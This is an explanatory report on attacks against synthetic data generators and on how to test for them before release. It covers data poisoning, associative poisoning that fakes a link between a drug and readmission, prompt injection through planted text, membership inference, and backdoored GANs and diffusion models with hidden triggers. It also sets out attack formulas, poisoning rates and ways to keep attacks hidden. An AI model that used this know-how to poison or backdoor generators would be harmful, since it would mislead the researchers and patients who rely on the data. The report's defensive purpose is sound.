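# Poisoning and malicious-query attacks on synthetic data generators, and how to test for them before release

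## What is a synthetic data generator, and where can an attacker reach it?

A synthetic data generator is an algorithm that takes real data or a written prompt and outputs artificial data meant to resemble real data. The output can be a table, images, video or text. *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (De Wilde, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a United Nations University policy guideline, counts large language models as generators because their output reflects the data that went into them, including its gaps.

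Organizations often build synthetic data generators to protect privacy. A bank or hospital that may not share its records can instead share an invented table with the same statistical patterns. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that government initiatives in the United States, Britain and Israel have begun to release synthetic census data, and that more than ten well-funded companies sell synthetic data generation. Other users have too little data, and an image generator is a cheap way to enlarge a small training set. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) examines this use as a route for attack. Developers also train language models on text that other models wrote. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as increasingly common and its security implications as poorly understood.

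A hospital may want university researchers to study why patients return after discharge. Its table has one row per stay, with columns for age, sex, diagnosis, medication and whether the patient came back within thirty days. Privacy law keeps the table inside the hospital, so the hospital hires a company to train a generator on it, and the researchers receive 50,000 invented stays. The hospital is the data owner, the company is the provider and the researchers are the receiver. *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out these roles and notes that an owner able to run a generator doesn't need a provider. *Building a synthetic data network in Canada* presents a similar real project, a plan by the Digital Health Discovery Platform (DHDP) to connect hospitals through synthetic data.

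### The main families of generators

The statistical generators work from marginals. A marginal is the distribution of one feature, such as the share of patients in each age band; a two-way marginal covers two features together, such as age band and diagnosis. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading methods as a loop that selects the marginal that would improve the model most, measures it with random noise added for privacy, and generates rows that agree with everything measured so far.

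Such a generator reproduces an association, the statistical dependence between two or more features, only if the marginals it measured contain that association. One gauge of dependence is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values and equals zero when the two features are independent. The PrivBayes method picks its marginals using a privacy-friendly substitute for this quantity. Statisticians have used PrivBayes to publish figures on live births.

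The other families use neural networks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into records, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those records from real ones. CTGAN is a GAN for tables that mix numbers with categories. A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a short code and learns to rebuild the record from it. Decoding a random code then produces a new record. TVAE is the version for tables. A normalizing flow learns a chain of reversible steps from simple random noise to realistic data, which lets it compute exactly how probable any record is.

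Diffusion models learn to remove noise gradually added to real examples, so they can turn pure noise into a new image or, in the case of TabDDPM, a new table row. Language models produce records as text. GReaT, for example, fine-tunes a pretrained language model on table rows written out in words.

Quality varies a good deal between families of generators, even without an attack. Cormode and colleagues cite a benchmark of 12 generators with formal privacy protection on 7 datasets, in which most of the GAN-based methods struggled to reproduce one-way marginals. A strange age distribution in the synthetic data may therefore come from sabotage or from an ordinary weak generator.

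### Five points of attack

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a survey by Sun, Zhu and colleagues first published in 2021, sorts attacks by the part of a GAN or an autoencoder they involve: the training data, the random code, the two networks or the generated data. The hospital's pipeline also includes steps before and after the model, and an attacker can reach it at five points.

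**Source data.** Anyone who can write to the patient table before training can poison it. Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data the attacker controls, so flipping the readmission value in one row out of ten gives a rate of 10 percent. Liu and colleagues tested rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent. These are plausible for a dishonest owner or provider but very high for an outsider.

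Some poisoning degrades everything the model does, but it can also be narrowly aimed. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack on the association between chosen pairs of features, which could make a harmless drug appear to be linked to readmission. Developers whose generators learn from the open web have a far larger source to guard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains behind them and replace the content.

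**Training and settings.** The provider chooses the type of model, the length of training and the software. A saboteur inside the company can leave the data alone and instead stop training early or substitute a cruder model. In separate experiments, Liu and colleagues cut training from 100 passes over the data to 10 and replaced the deep model with a mixture of ten bell curves. An attacker can also target the code, including the random number generator and any third-party libraries.

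Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, and an attacker may have altered the parameters in the model file. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack model poisoning. The altered model can contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a special input called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model seems normal. Researchers have found backdoors that persist after the developer trains the model further.

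A generator can also pass a backdoor to models trained on its output. *Data-Chain Backdoor* describes an attack in which a diffusion model (the upstream model) produces poisoned images, and a classifier trained on those images (the downstream model) acquires the backdoor.

Sources differ on how much control a backdoor requires. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* treats control of the training process as a requirement. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about predictive models, say an attacker can succeed by controlling some of the training data and the inputs at test time, and they list control of the source code as another route. A developer should plan for the easier attack, in which someone plants the trigger just by supplying records.

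**Inputs at the time of use.** Early products gave attackers little access at this point. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, providers between 2018 and 2022 typically trained a model, produced one synthetic dataset and discarded the model. Newer products let customers query the model through an interface, request rows that meet a condition, or retrain it on their own data.

Anyone who handles the released table between the provider and the researchers can tamper with it. Liu and colleagues simulated this by doubling every numeric column and, separately, by adding heavy random noise. A curious recipient looking for traces of real patients also starts with this table.

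### Hostile input and prying queries

"Query injection" has no settled meaning. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy defines query access (the ability to send queries to a trained model and receive its output) and prompt injection, but not query injection. In software security, the phrase suggests databases. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry, *CWE-943*, for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in the logic of a data query. In research on language models, *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defending applications built on such models, uses "query" to mean the model's whole input, which has an instruction part and a data part. The attack hides an instruction in the data part.

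The database flaw and the language-model flaw both arise because instructions and data share a channel. Vassilev and colleagues liken the language-model flaw to the weakness behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. This report uses "query injection" to mean any hostile input given to a generator at the time of use, whether instructions, examples or database code. Prompt injection is the narrower case in which a language model treats text in its input as an instruction although its operator did not intend it to. If the hospital's provider ran a language model that read doctors' notes before writing synthetic ones, a sentence planted in one note could change what the model wrote for the rest.

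Queries that extract private data are a separate problem, because they need not contain anything hostile. Suppose an attacker knows the details of a 93-year-old woman with a rare blood disorder and wants to find out whether she was a patient. The attacker could request thousands of rows for women of that age with that disorder and check how many closely match her details. This would be a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. An honest customer making the same requests would get the same kind of output. A filter for malicious instructions would miss these requests, and a limit on what the generator reveals about individuals would not stop a planted instruction. Some attacks combine the two problems, since an injected instruction can tell a model to disclose confidential text in its input.

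### How much an attacker can see

Cormode and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the generator. A no-box attacker sees only the released data. A black-box attacker can query the model and draw new samples from it. A white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In the hospital example, the researchers have no-box access, a customer of the company's online interface has black-box access, and an engineer at the company has white-box access.

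The level of access that deserves the most attention depends on the product. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) calls the no-box setting the most realistic for synthetic data, since organisations release the data and keep the model confidential. Ganev and De Cristofaro, however, see the market moving towards open access to the model. Another argument for no-box testing is that some stronger attacks train hundreds of imitation generators, and a single modern generator can take hours to train. That is a good reason for an auditor to save computing time, but a well-funded attacker may not be so constrained.

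These levels don't cover what an attacker can change. A clerk who enters diagnoses at the hospital can poison the training data without seeing the generator. A researcher who downloads the model's parameters may be unable to alter the copy that others use.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change the distribution of a system's outputs. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data,

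P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If you train the generator twice, once with a certain patient in the table and once without her, the formula guarantees that no outcome, such as a particular synthetic table or set of model parameters, is much more probable in one case than in the other. Anyone who studies the outcome can therefore learn little about whether she was in the table. The number ε limits the factor by which the two probabilities can differ, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The number δ is a small allowance for failure.

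Developers usually meet the condition by adding calibrated noise during training. For neural networks, the standard method is DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on every training step and then adds noise to the result. After this training, the model's owner can generate any number of synthetic tables from it without further privacy loss, but retraining on sensitive data adds to the loss.

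The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which puts the permitted factor above 300 million. A bound that loose proves little by itself, although the real leakage may be far smaller, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing with actual attacks alongside the theoretical analysis. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about groups. If patients on one drug return more often, a good synthetic table should show it.

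### How to measure damage, and who can

Two properties of synthetic data matter here. Fidelity is how closely the data match the statistics of the real data, and utility is how well they serve a given task. Three of the measures that Liu and colleagues use are for fidelity:

- The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far. Shifting every patient's age by five years gives a distance of five.
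- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40 percent of real patients but 55 percent of synthetic ones are under 60, and the gap is no wider at any other age, the statistic is 0.15.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ], is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same values. It is zero when they match and grows very large when Q almost never produces something common in P.

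To measure utility, they train a model on the synthetic records and test it on held-out real records.

The same attack can change one measure a lot and another very little. When Liu and colleagues doubled the numeric columns of finished synthetic tables, the Wasserstein distance rose by 856 percent on average. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple classifier, fell by 18 percent, while that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by about 1 percent. Replacing the generator with the crude mixture model raised the Wasserstein distance by only 7 percent and lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 2 percent. Liu and colleagues infer that this kind of sabotage is harder to detect through divergence. A tester who computed only the Wasserstein distance would have missed it, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic rose by 277 percent in the same test.

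All of these measures require real data, which the receiver usually doesn't have. The hospital made a synthetic table because the researchers weren't allowed to see the patient table. They can look for impossible rows, such as a male patient recorded as pregnant, or compare the age distribution with published national figures, but a false link between a drug and readmission would look to them like a real finding. The hospital can make the full comparison. If someone poisoned the records before the hospital drew its reference copy, though, the synthetic data will match the corrupted original and pass.

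## How do poisoned records change the data a generator produces?

A generator reproduces the statistical patterns in its training data, so an attacker who rewrites enough records can change those patterns without tampering with the model itself. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls broadly damaging attacks untargeted and narrowly aimed ones targeted. A disgruntled insider at the hospital might use an untargeted attack to make the synthetic table useless. A drug company might use a targeted attack to make a rival's medicine appear to cause readmissions, while the rest of the table still looks sound.

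### Broad damage

Liu and colleagues ran two untargeted attacks on CTGAN, TVAE and a normalizing flow. They assumed the attacker can't know how the recipient will use the synthetic data, and so tries to make that data as different from the real data as possible. They trained each generator on three public tables covering census incomes, law students and personal loans, with 21,000 to 50,000 rows each. They measured utility with a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network.

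The simpler attack, label flipping, reverses the outcome column in some rows and leaves the other columns unchanged. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, the neural network's accuracy fell by 2.87 percent compared with training on clean synthetic data. It fell by 4.34 percent with 30 percent flipped and by 44.03 percent with 50 percent flipped.

The table gives percentage changes from the clean baseline, averaged over the nine combinations of generator and dataset.

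| Tampering | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flipped | −1.3 | −4.7 | −2.9 | +388 |
| 30% of labels flipped | −2.1 | −9.4 | −4.3 | +284 |
| 50% of labels flipped | −43.2 | −41.0 | −44.0 | +295 |
| Top 50% of features kept | −24.6 | −21.5 | −23.0 | +430 |
| Top 30% of features kept | −2.0 | −6.4 | −2.8 | +650 |
| Top 10% of features kept | −2.0 | −11.8 | −8.9 | +2,927 |
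| Random numbers in place of the real data | −23.8 | −8.6 | −55.5 | +1,335 |
| Training cut to 10 passes | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | +100 |
| Heavy noise added to the output | −41.3 | −0.8 | −2.2 | +1,079 |

The collapse between 30 and 50 percent has a simple explanation. Suppose a patient's real chance of returning is p, and the attacker flips a randomly chosen share r of the labels. In the poisoned table, patients like this one return with probability

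p′ = r + (1 − 2r) · p

If p is 0.8, p′ is 0.74 at r = 0.1 and 0.62 at r = 0.3. Both values are above one half, so a classifier that must answer yes or no still answers yes. At r = 0.5, p′ is 0.5 for every patient, so the label is equally likely to be yes or no. A relative fall of 44 percent in accuracy would take a classifier from 90 percent to about 50 percent.

Accuracy therefore understates the harm at low flip rates. If one label in ten is flipped, a patient whose real risk is 5 percent appears to have a risk of 14 percent. A researcher who only needs a yes or no would hardly notice, but one who is estimating risks or costs would get badly wrong answers. The attack also raises the overall readmission rate in the table. If 15 percent of patients really return, the rate rises to 22 percent with one label in ten flipped and 36 percent with three in ten, a discrepancy that anyone who knows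 the hospital's real rate could spot.

The other attack, feature suppression, ranks the features by their importance to a random forest, keeps the top 10, 30 or 50 percent, and deletes or blanks the rest. Liu and colleagues describe it as removing important features, although it keeps the most important ones. Keeping fewer features should do more damage, and the Wasserstein distance follows that pattern, but all three classifiers lost the most accuracy when the attacker kept half the features. This contradicts the paper's statement that damage grows as the share kept shrinks. A table with one strong predictor and a label may be easy to model, but that would not explain why keeping half was so much worse than keeping 30 percent. A receiver with a list of the expected columns would notice the attack at once, because most of them would be missing or empty.

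The Wasserstein distance is also puzzling for label flipping. It rose by 388 percent at the lowest flip rate and by less than 300 percent at the higher ones, although flipping more labels should move the one affected column further from the truth. The published tables give averages without a measure of spread, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of this. A tester could not use the distance to estimate how many labels an attacker had flipped.

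For comparison, cruder tampering reduced the classifiers' accuracy by widely varying amounts. Stopping the training early reduced it by 1 to 2 percent, close to the drop from flipping one label in ten. Adding heavy noise to the finished table severely reduced the logistic regression's accuracy but barely affected the other two classifiers. Only flipping half the labels reduced all three classifiers' accuracy by more than 40 percent.

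Liu and colleagues also replaced the real data with random numbers before training. The random forest's accuracy fell by only 8.6 percent, even though a classifier can't learn anything about incomes or loans from random numbers. The loss was probably small because some outcomes are much more common than others. If nine customers in ten turn down a loan, a model that always predicts "no" is 90 percent accurate.

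Liu and colleagues conclude that even small perturbations can substantially reduce predictive performance. Their fidelity measures support this, but label flipping caused large losses in accuracy only at the 50 percent rate. Even their lowest rate, 10 percent, means altering thousands of rows. They also average the results over the generators, so readers can't tell whether one resists poisoning better than the others.

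### Changing a single association

Associative poisoning changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. With two yes-or-no features, A and B, every record has both, only A, only B or neither, and P11, P10, P01 and P00 are the shares of records in those four groups. To create a positive association, the attacker replaces some of the records that have only B, equal to a share x of all records, with records that have neither feature. The attacker then replaces an equal number of records that have only A with records that have both.

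| | without B | with B |
|---|---|---|
| without A | P00 + x | P01 − x |
| with A | P10 − x | P11 + x |

Every row and every column of this table contains one +x and one −x, so the totals don't move. The share of records with A, which we can call a, is the same as before, and so is b, the share with B. The correlation between the two features is

φ = (P00 · P11 − P01 · P10) / √( a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) )

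The denominator depends only on a and b, so it stays the same. The new numerator is

(P00 + x)(P11 + x) − (P01 − x)(P10 − x) = P00 · P11 − P01 · P10 + x · (P00 + P01 + P10 + P11)

The four shares add up to one, so the numerator grows by exactly x. The correlation rises linearly as the attacker moves more records, until one of the two shrinking cells is empty. An attacker can also hide a real association by setting x to P01 · P10 − P00 · P11, which brings the numerator to zero and makes the features independent. If the features are positively associated, this x is negative, so the attacker moves records in the opposite direction.

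The attack's designers give an example from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with labelled features. Of the training images, 26 percent show a woman without high cheekbones, 29 percent a man without them, 32 percent a woman with them and 13 percent a man with them. The denominator is √(0.45 · 0.55 · 0.42 · 0.58), or about 0.246. The correlation between being male and having high cheekbones starts at

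(0.26 · 0.13 − 0.29 · 0.32) / 0.246 = −0.24

With x = 0.29, the largest value possible, the four shares become 0.55, 0, 0.03 and 0.42, and the correlation becomes

(0.55 · 0.42 − 0 · 0.03) / 0.246 = 0.94

The collection still has 42 percent men and 45 percent high cheekbones, but every man now has high cheekbones and almost no woman does.

Each unit of x requires two replacements, so this attack replaced 58 percent of the dataset, or 70,170 images. The replacements came from the part of CelebA reserved for testing, which holds about 40,500 images. Only about 5,300 of those would show a man with high cheekbones, but the attack needed 35,085 such images. Each would therefore have been used six or seven times on average. A search for duplicate images would probably have exposed the attack at this strength.

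An attacker can link a rare feature to another feature by changing far fewer rows. Suppose that 10 percent of the hospital's patients take a certain drug, and that 15 percent of all patients return, whether or not they take it. The attacker sets x to 0.01. In 1 percent of the rows, a patient on the drug who stayed well now returns. In another 1 percent, a patient not on the drug who returned now stays well. The overall readmission rate is still 15 percent, but it's now 25 percent for patients on the drug and 14 percent for everyone else. By flipping labels in just 2 percent of the rows, the attacker has made patients on the drug appear nearly twice as likely to return as other patients. The correlation between the drug and readmission is only 0.09, so even a weak correlation can reflect a dangerous false finding.

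### Do generators learn the false association?

Experiments with the attack used two image generators, one combining a GAN with diffusion and the other a pure diffusion model. The training data came from CelebA and Recipe1M, a set of food photographs labelled by ingredient. For each setting, ten clean and ten poisoned models were trained with different random seeds, and each model took four to eight days on a single GPU. Separate classifiers then identified which features appeared in the generated images.

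| Feature pair | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones and male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil and eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

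All six correlations moved in the intended direction by statistically significant amounts, but they changed much less than in the training data. For cheekbones and sex, the attack raised the correlation to 0.94 in the training images but only to 0.44 in the GAN's output and 0.16 in the diffusion model's. The attack's designers give two reasons: image generators learn to make convincing pictures and only roughly match the statistics of the originals, and the classifiers sometimes mislabel generated images, which weakens the measured correlation. For olive oil and eggs, the change was too small to matter in practice.

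Statistical tests found no significant difference in the frequencies of single features between clean and poisoned models, but they could easily have missed a moderate shift. The tests compared ten models with ten others, and results varied widely between runs. The measured share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6 to 51 percent across the twenty GANs, against 45 percent in the training data. The derivation guarantees unchanged frequencies in the training data, but a generator may still distort them.

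The designers measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in two sets of pictures. A lower score is better. They describe the scores of clean and poisoned models as nearly identical. Most of the differences were small, but three of the six comparisons were statistically significant. The poisoned GANs scored worse for both pairs of facial features and better for vanilla and baking soda. The designers reply that a real victim would have no clean models to compare with. The victim would also compute FID as the designers did, by comparing each generator's output with its own training set, so a poisoned generator that faithfully copies poisoned data would score well.

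A further experiment tested attackers who control less of the data. It used the GAN and a pair of features on which the attack had worked well, open mouth and lipstick, and raised the attacker's share of the dataset in steps of 5 percentage points up to 30 percent. At 5 percent, the ten poisoned models did not differ significantly from the clean ones. From 10 percent upwards they did, and the association between the two features grew steadily with the attacker's share. This doesn't establish that shares below 10 percent are safe, because both features are common and ten models per step can reveal only fairly large effects.

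For numerical features, the attacker can swap values between records. If records i and j exchange their values of Y, the covariance of X and Y changes by

(Xi − Xj)(Yj − Yi) / n

where n is the number of records. Each column keeps exactly the same set of values, so no statistic computed on a single column can change. In images, a clean swap is impossible, so the designers looked for similar pictures with suitable average amounts of red, green and blue. Of six such attacks on the GAN, only one had a significant effect at the usual 5 percent level. On the diffusion model, two attempts to weaken a correlation succeeded, while an attempt to strengthen one weakened it slightly instead.

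The designers list tables among the kinds of data still to test. A table may be easier to poison than a set of photographs, because an attacker who can edit an entry can make an exact swap without having to find a matching picture. It is not yet known how much of the false association would survive in the output of CTGAN or TVAE.

### How closely does a defender have to look?

A defender can check for associative poisoning in three ways. The first is to look at the samples, but in the face experiments, poisoned and clean generators produced equally realistic pictures with the same kinds of flaws. The second is to compute summary figures, such as the frequency of each feature or an overall quality score (FID). The attack is designed to leave the frequencies unchanged, and the changes in FID were too small and inconsistent to serve as a warning. The third is to examine features jointly, which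 reveals the false association. The attack's designers consider this unrealistic for a victim because joint statistics need exponentially more computing and storage.

Checking the complete joint distribution is impractical, because forty yes-or-no features have about a trillion possible combinations. Checking pairs is much easier, because d features form only d(d − 1)/2 of them. Forty features make 780 pairs, and a hospital table with 15 columns makes 105, which a laptop can check in seconds. The designers' proposed countermeasure begins by computing the mutual information of every labelled pair. Getting the labels is the hard part for images, but a table's columns already provide them.

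The statistical generators already have to measure such relationships. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), a paper on releasing behavioural health data, names MST, AIM and PrivMRF as examples. AIM also accepts a list of the statistics that matter most to the data's users and fits its model to those. The list reduces the work of checking, but it may also help an attacker. If the researchers care most about drugs and readmission, an attacker would probably choose that pair, and AIM would prioritise reproducing it.

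The harder problem is knowing what the correct value should be. In the earlier example, the false link between the drug and readmission has a correlation of 0.09. Real associations in the same table, such as the one between age and diagnosis, could be many times stronger, so a list of the strongest pairs would not include the false one. A tester could find it by comparing correlations with those in a trusted sample. In 1,000 records from before the attack, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.03, so a gap of 0.09 would stand out. Someone who tests all 105 pairs at the usual 5 percent level should still expect about five false alarms, and would need a stricter threshold or a doctor's opinion on each suspicious pair.

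An attacker who expects a pairwise check could instead change how three features relate to each other. Three yes-or-no features form eight cells, and the attacker can raise four of the cell counts and lower the other four by the same amount so that every two-way table stays the same. The drug might then appear to raise readmissions among women and lower them among men, with the two changes cancelling out overall. Associative poisoning has a version for several features, but its designers did not test it because they expected to run short of matching replacement images. Fifteen columns make 455 groups of three, which is still manageable, but each cell holds fewer patients than in a two-way table, so the estimates are noisier.

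### Genetic sequences and location data

Research on DNA models adds evidence that a small poisoning rate can be enough when the target is narrow. *Poisoning the Genome* describes experiments on Evo 2 and GENERator, two models that learn from genetic sequences and can write new ones. The researchers poisoned less than 1 percent of the training sequences. Both models then produced biologically implausible DNA in the targeted contexts but kept their other abilities. The attack relies on triggers, here short stretches of DNA that set off the attacker's chosen continuation.

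One of the triggers failed. It used the TATA box, a common sequence near the start of many genes. GENERator processes DNA in blocks of six letters, and the trigger's last block was among the most frequent in the training data, so the many clean examples of what follows that block outweighed the poisoned ones. Similarly, altering two percent of the rows was enough in the hospital example because few patients took the drug. The same number of altered rows would have had much less effect on the synthetic data for a drug that half the patients took. A poisoning rate for the whole dataset can therefore look harmless even when poisoned rows dominate the few records that matter.

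Published poisoning attacks on differentially private table generators are hard to find. For text, *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) offers a defence, a private generator with a formal certificate against poisoning. The closest attack concerns location data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data*, studied systems that collect people's travel routes under local differential privacy. In these systems there is no trusted provider to add the noise. Each person's device adds it before sending a report M(x) about the true value x, and for any two values x and x′ and any report y,

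P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) = y]

This condition keeps the server from learning much about anyone's real route. It also makes a fake report hard to recognise, since a strange report could be a genuine one distorted by random noise.

Two of the systems that Hsu and colleagues attacked, PrivTC and LDPTrace, generate synthetic routes on the server. LDPTrace divides the map into regions and uses noisy reports from users to estimate how often people move from each region to the next. To create a route, the server draws a length and a starting region, then adds one step at a time according to those estimates. Fake users who keep reporting a certain step raise its estimated probability, so more synthetic routes include it. A travel agency could use this to make its routes look popular, and a taxi company could fake congestion to send rivals on a detour.

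The attacker needs fake routes that contain as many of the target segments as possible, can be travelled in the time available, and aren't duplicated so often that they look suspicious. Hsu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for such routes without listing every possible one. A route's score counts its target segments and gives longer ones more weight. When 20 percent of the users were fake, the average route's score rose to more than four times its normal level. The effect was strong for most, but not all, of the systems and datasets.

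Twenty percent is a large share, but an attacker can reach it in an open service by buying fake accounts. Hsu and colleagues put the price of a fake phone-verified Google account at about 3 cents and that of a fake Facebook or X account at about 30 cents. In a service with a million real users, the attacker would need 250,000 fake accounts to reach 20 percent, which would cost between $7,500 and $75,000 at those prices.

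## How can a generator be made to hide a trigger?

A false association planted by poisoning shows up throughout a generator's output, so a tester who compares the right pair of features with trusted data can find it. A backdoor is harder to find because it affects the output only when the input contains the trigger.

An attacker can hide the trigger in the random noise a generator starts from, such as a GAN's list of random numbers (the noise vector) or a diffusion model's image of random pixels. Some generators also take a class label, such as a diagnosis, or a written prompt, and an attacker can hide a trigger there too.

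In the hospital example, an insider at the company could build a generator that turns ordinary noise into plausible invented stays but turns one secret noise vector into a real patient's record. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, mention real personal information and data biased against a disadvantaged group as possible targets, though their experiments used images and sound.

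### The attacker's two goals

Rawat and colleagues state the goals formally. Users draw noise Z from a distribution P_sample, and a clean generator would turn it into data that follow P_data. The attacker chooses a distribution of triggered inputs, P_trigger, and a distribution of outputs, P_target. The backdoored generator G* should then satisfy two conditions, where "~" means "follows the distribution":

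- Stealth: G*(Z) ~ P_data when Z ~ P_sample
- Control: G*(Z*) ~ P_target when Z* ~ P_trigger

During training, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for each goal:

L = L_stealth + λ · L_control

A larger λ makes the trigger more reliable but risks distorting the ordinary output.

If the target is something a clean generator would never produce, such as an offensive image, the attack is stealthy only if ordinary sampling has zero probability of drawing a trigger. An attacker can easily arrange this by using a single point as the trigger, because any single point in a continuous distribution has probability zero.

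The attacker may not need access to the generator after releasing it. Software draws its "random" numbers in an order fixed by a starting value, the seed. An attacker could publish the model with example code that sets the seed, and make the trigger a noise vector that this code will draw.

### Autoencoders and GANs

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) presented the first backdoor attack on autoencoders and GANs. For the autoencoder, they stamped a coloured square on some of the training images and trained the model to return an altered image, such as one with inverted colours, whenever the square was present. On CelebA, the mean squared error (the average squared difference between pixel values) was 0.0036 for triggered images. For clean images it was 0.0031, only 0.0004 higher than for a model without the backdoor.

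Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the GAN's noise vector, by setting one number to an extreme value, because a GAN has no input image to stamp. They trained the generator against two discriminators, one comparing its ordinary output with the full dataset and the other comparing its triggered output with the target images. In the CelebA experiment, the target images were all faces of women. The backdoored GAN's ordinary output had an FID of 5.5, about 2 percent better than a clean GAN's. The attacker must control the whole training process.

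Rawat and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison a generator just by adding target images to the training data. The target images had to make up at least 10 percent of the data, which destabilised training and made the attack easy to notice. A GAN's training data contain images but no noise vectors, so editing the data can't tie the target images to a trigger. The generator learns to produce the whole mixture, and at 10 percent a user who looks at 50 samples should expect to see about five target images.

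They also considered attaching a second generator with a switch that turns it on for triggered inputs. This meets both goals perfectly, but anyone who inspects the network can see the extra branch. Their three main attacks avoid such an obvious change:

- TrAIL trains a generator from scratch with the usual loss plus a penalty for missing the target. The attacker needs the training data.
- ReD starts from a finished generator and retrains it to keep its ordinary outputs while learning the target. The attacker needs only the model file.
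- ReX also starts from a finished model, but freezes the original parameters and trains only some added ones.

Rawat and colleagues used ReX on StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces, to make a secret noise vector produce a stop sign. The attack took less than a day on one GPU, whereas training StyleGAN takes more than 41 days on the same type of GPU. Ordinary faces changed by only about 2 percent per pixel on average. The added layer made the model 18 percent larger, which might not look suspicious to someone who can't compare it with the original.

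### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each training image x₀ with random noise ε. At step t, the noisy image is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 to almost 0, so the final image is nearly pure noise. The network learns to predict ε at every step so that it can reverse the process.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced BadDiffusion, which teaches the network a second path. For the poisoned share of the data, the noisy image becomes

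xₜ = √aₜ · y + (1 − √aₜ) · r + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

y is the target and r is a training image with the trigger stamped on it. Only the target remains when aₜ is 1, and only the stamped image and noise when aₜ is close to 0, so the network learns to turn noise containing the trigger into the target. In one demonstration, adding a pair of eyeglasses to the starting noise made a face generator produce a picture of a cat.

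The attacker must control the training data and the training loss, but can start from a public model. A poisoning rate of 5 percent was enough for most combinations of trigger and target on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The larger face model needed 20 percent.

The targets in BadDiffusion are single images. In *TrojDiff*, Chen, Song and Li (2023) added whole classes of images as targets. They made a CIFAR-10 model produce handwritten eights, a class absent from its training data, and a classifier recognised 99.6 percent of the triggered outputs as eights. When the target was horses, one of the model's own classes, the classifier recognised 84.7 percent of the triggered outputs, but it recognised only 90 percent of real horse photographs. To produce the triggered images, the attacker must control training and also run a modified version of the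 sampler, the procedure that removes the noise.

The original sampling method is slow, typically taking 1,000 steps according to *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024), so developers often switch to faster samplers. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, showed that BadDiffusion works with samplers that add fresh randomness at each step but not with many of the faster, deterministic ones. A deterministic sampler needs a correction twice as large to steer the image towards the target. VillanDiffusion adjusts the training loss accordingly, so the attacker doesn't have to change the victim's sampler. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of about 10 percent was enough for the attack to work in tests of seven fast samplers.

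### Triggers in the prompt

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion have a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a diffusion model that uses those numbers as guidance. An early attack called RickRolling altered the encoder. VillanDiffusion left the encoder unchanged and fine-tuned the diffusion model on captions that contained a trigger.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger word. If adding the word barely changed the encoder's output, the diffusion model couldn't distinguish triggered captions from clean ones and was about equally likely to produce the target for either. One word worked well with descriptions of celebrity faces but badly with descriptions of Pokémon.

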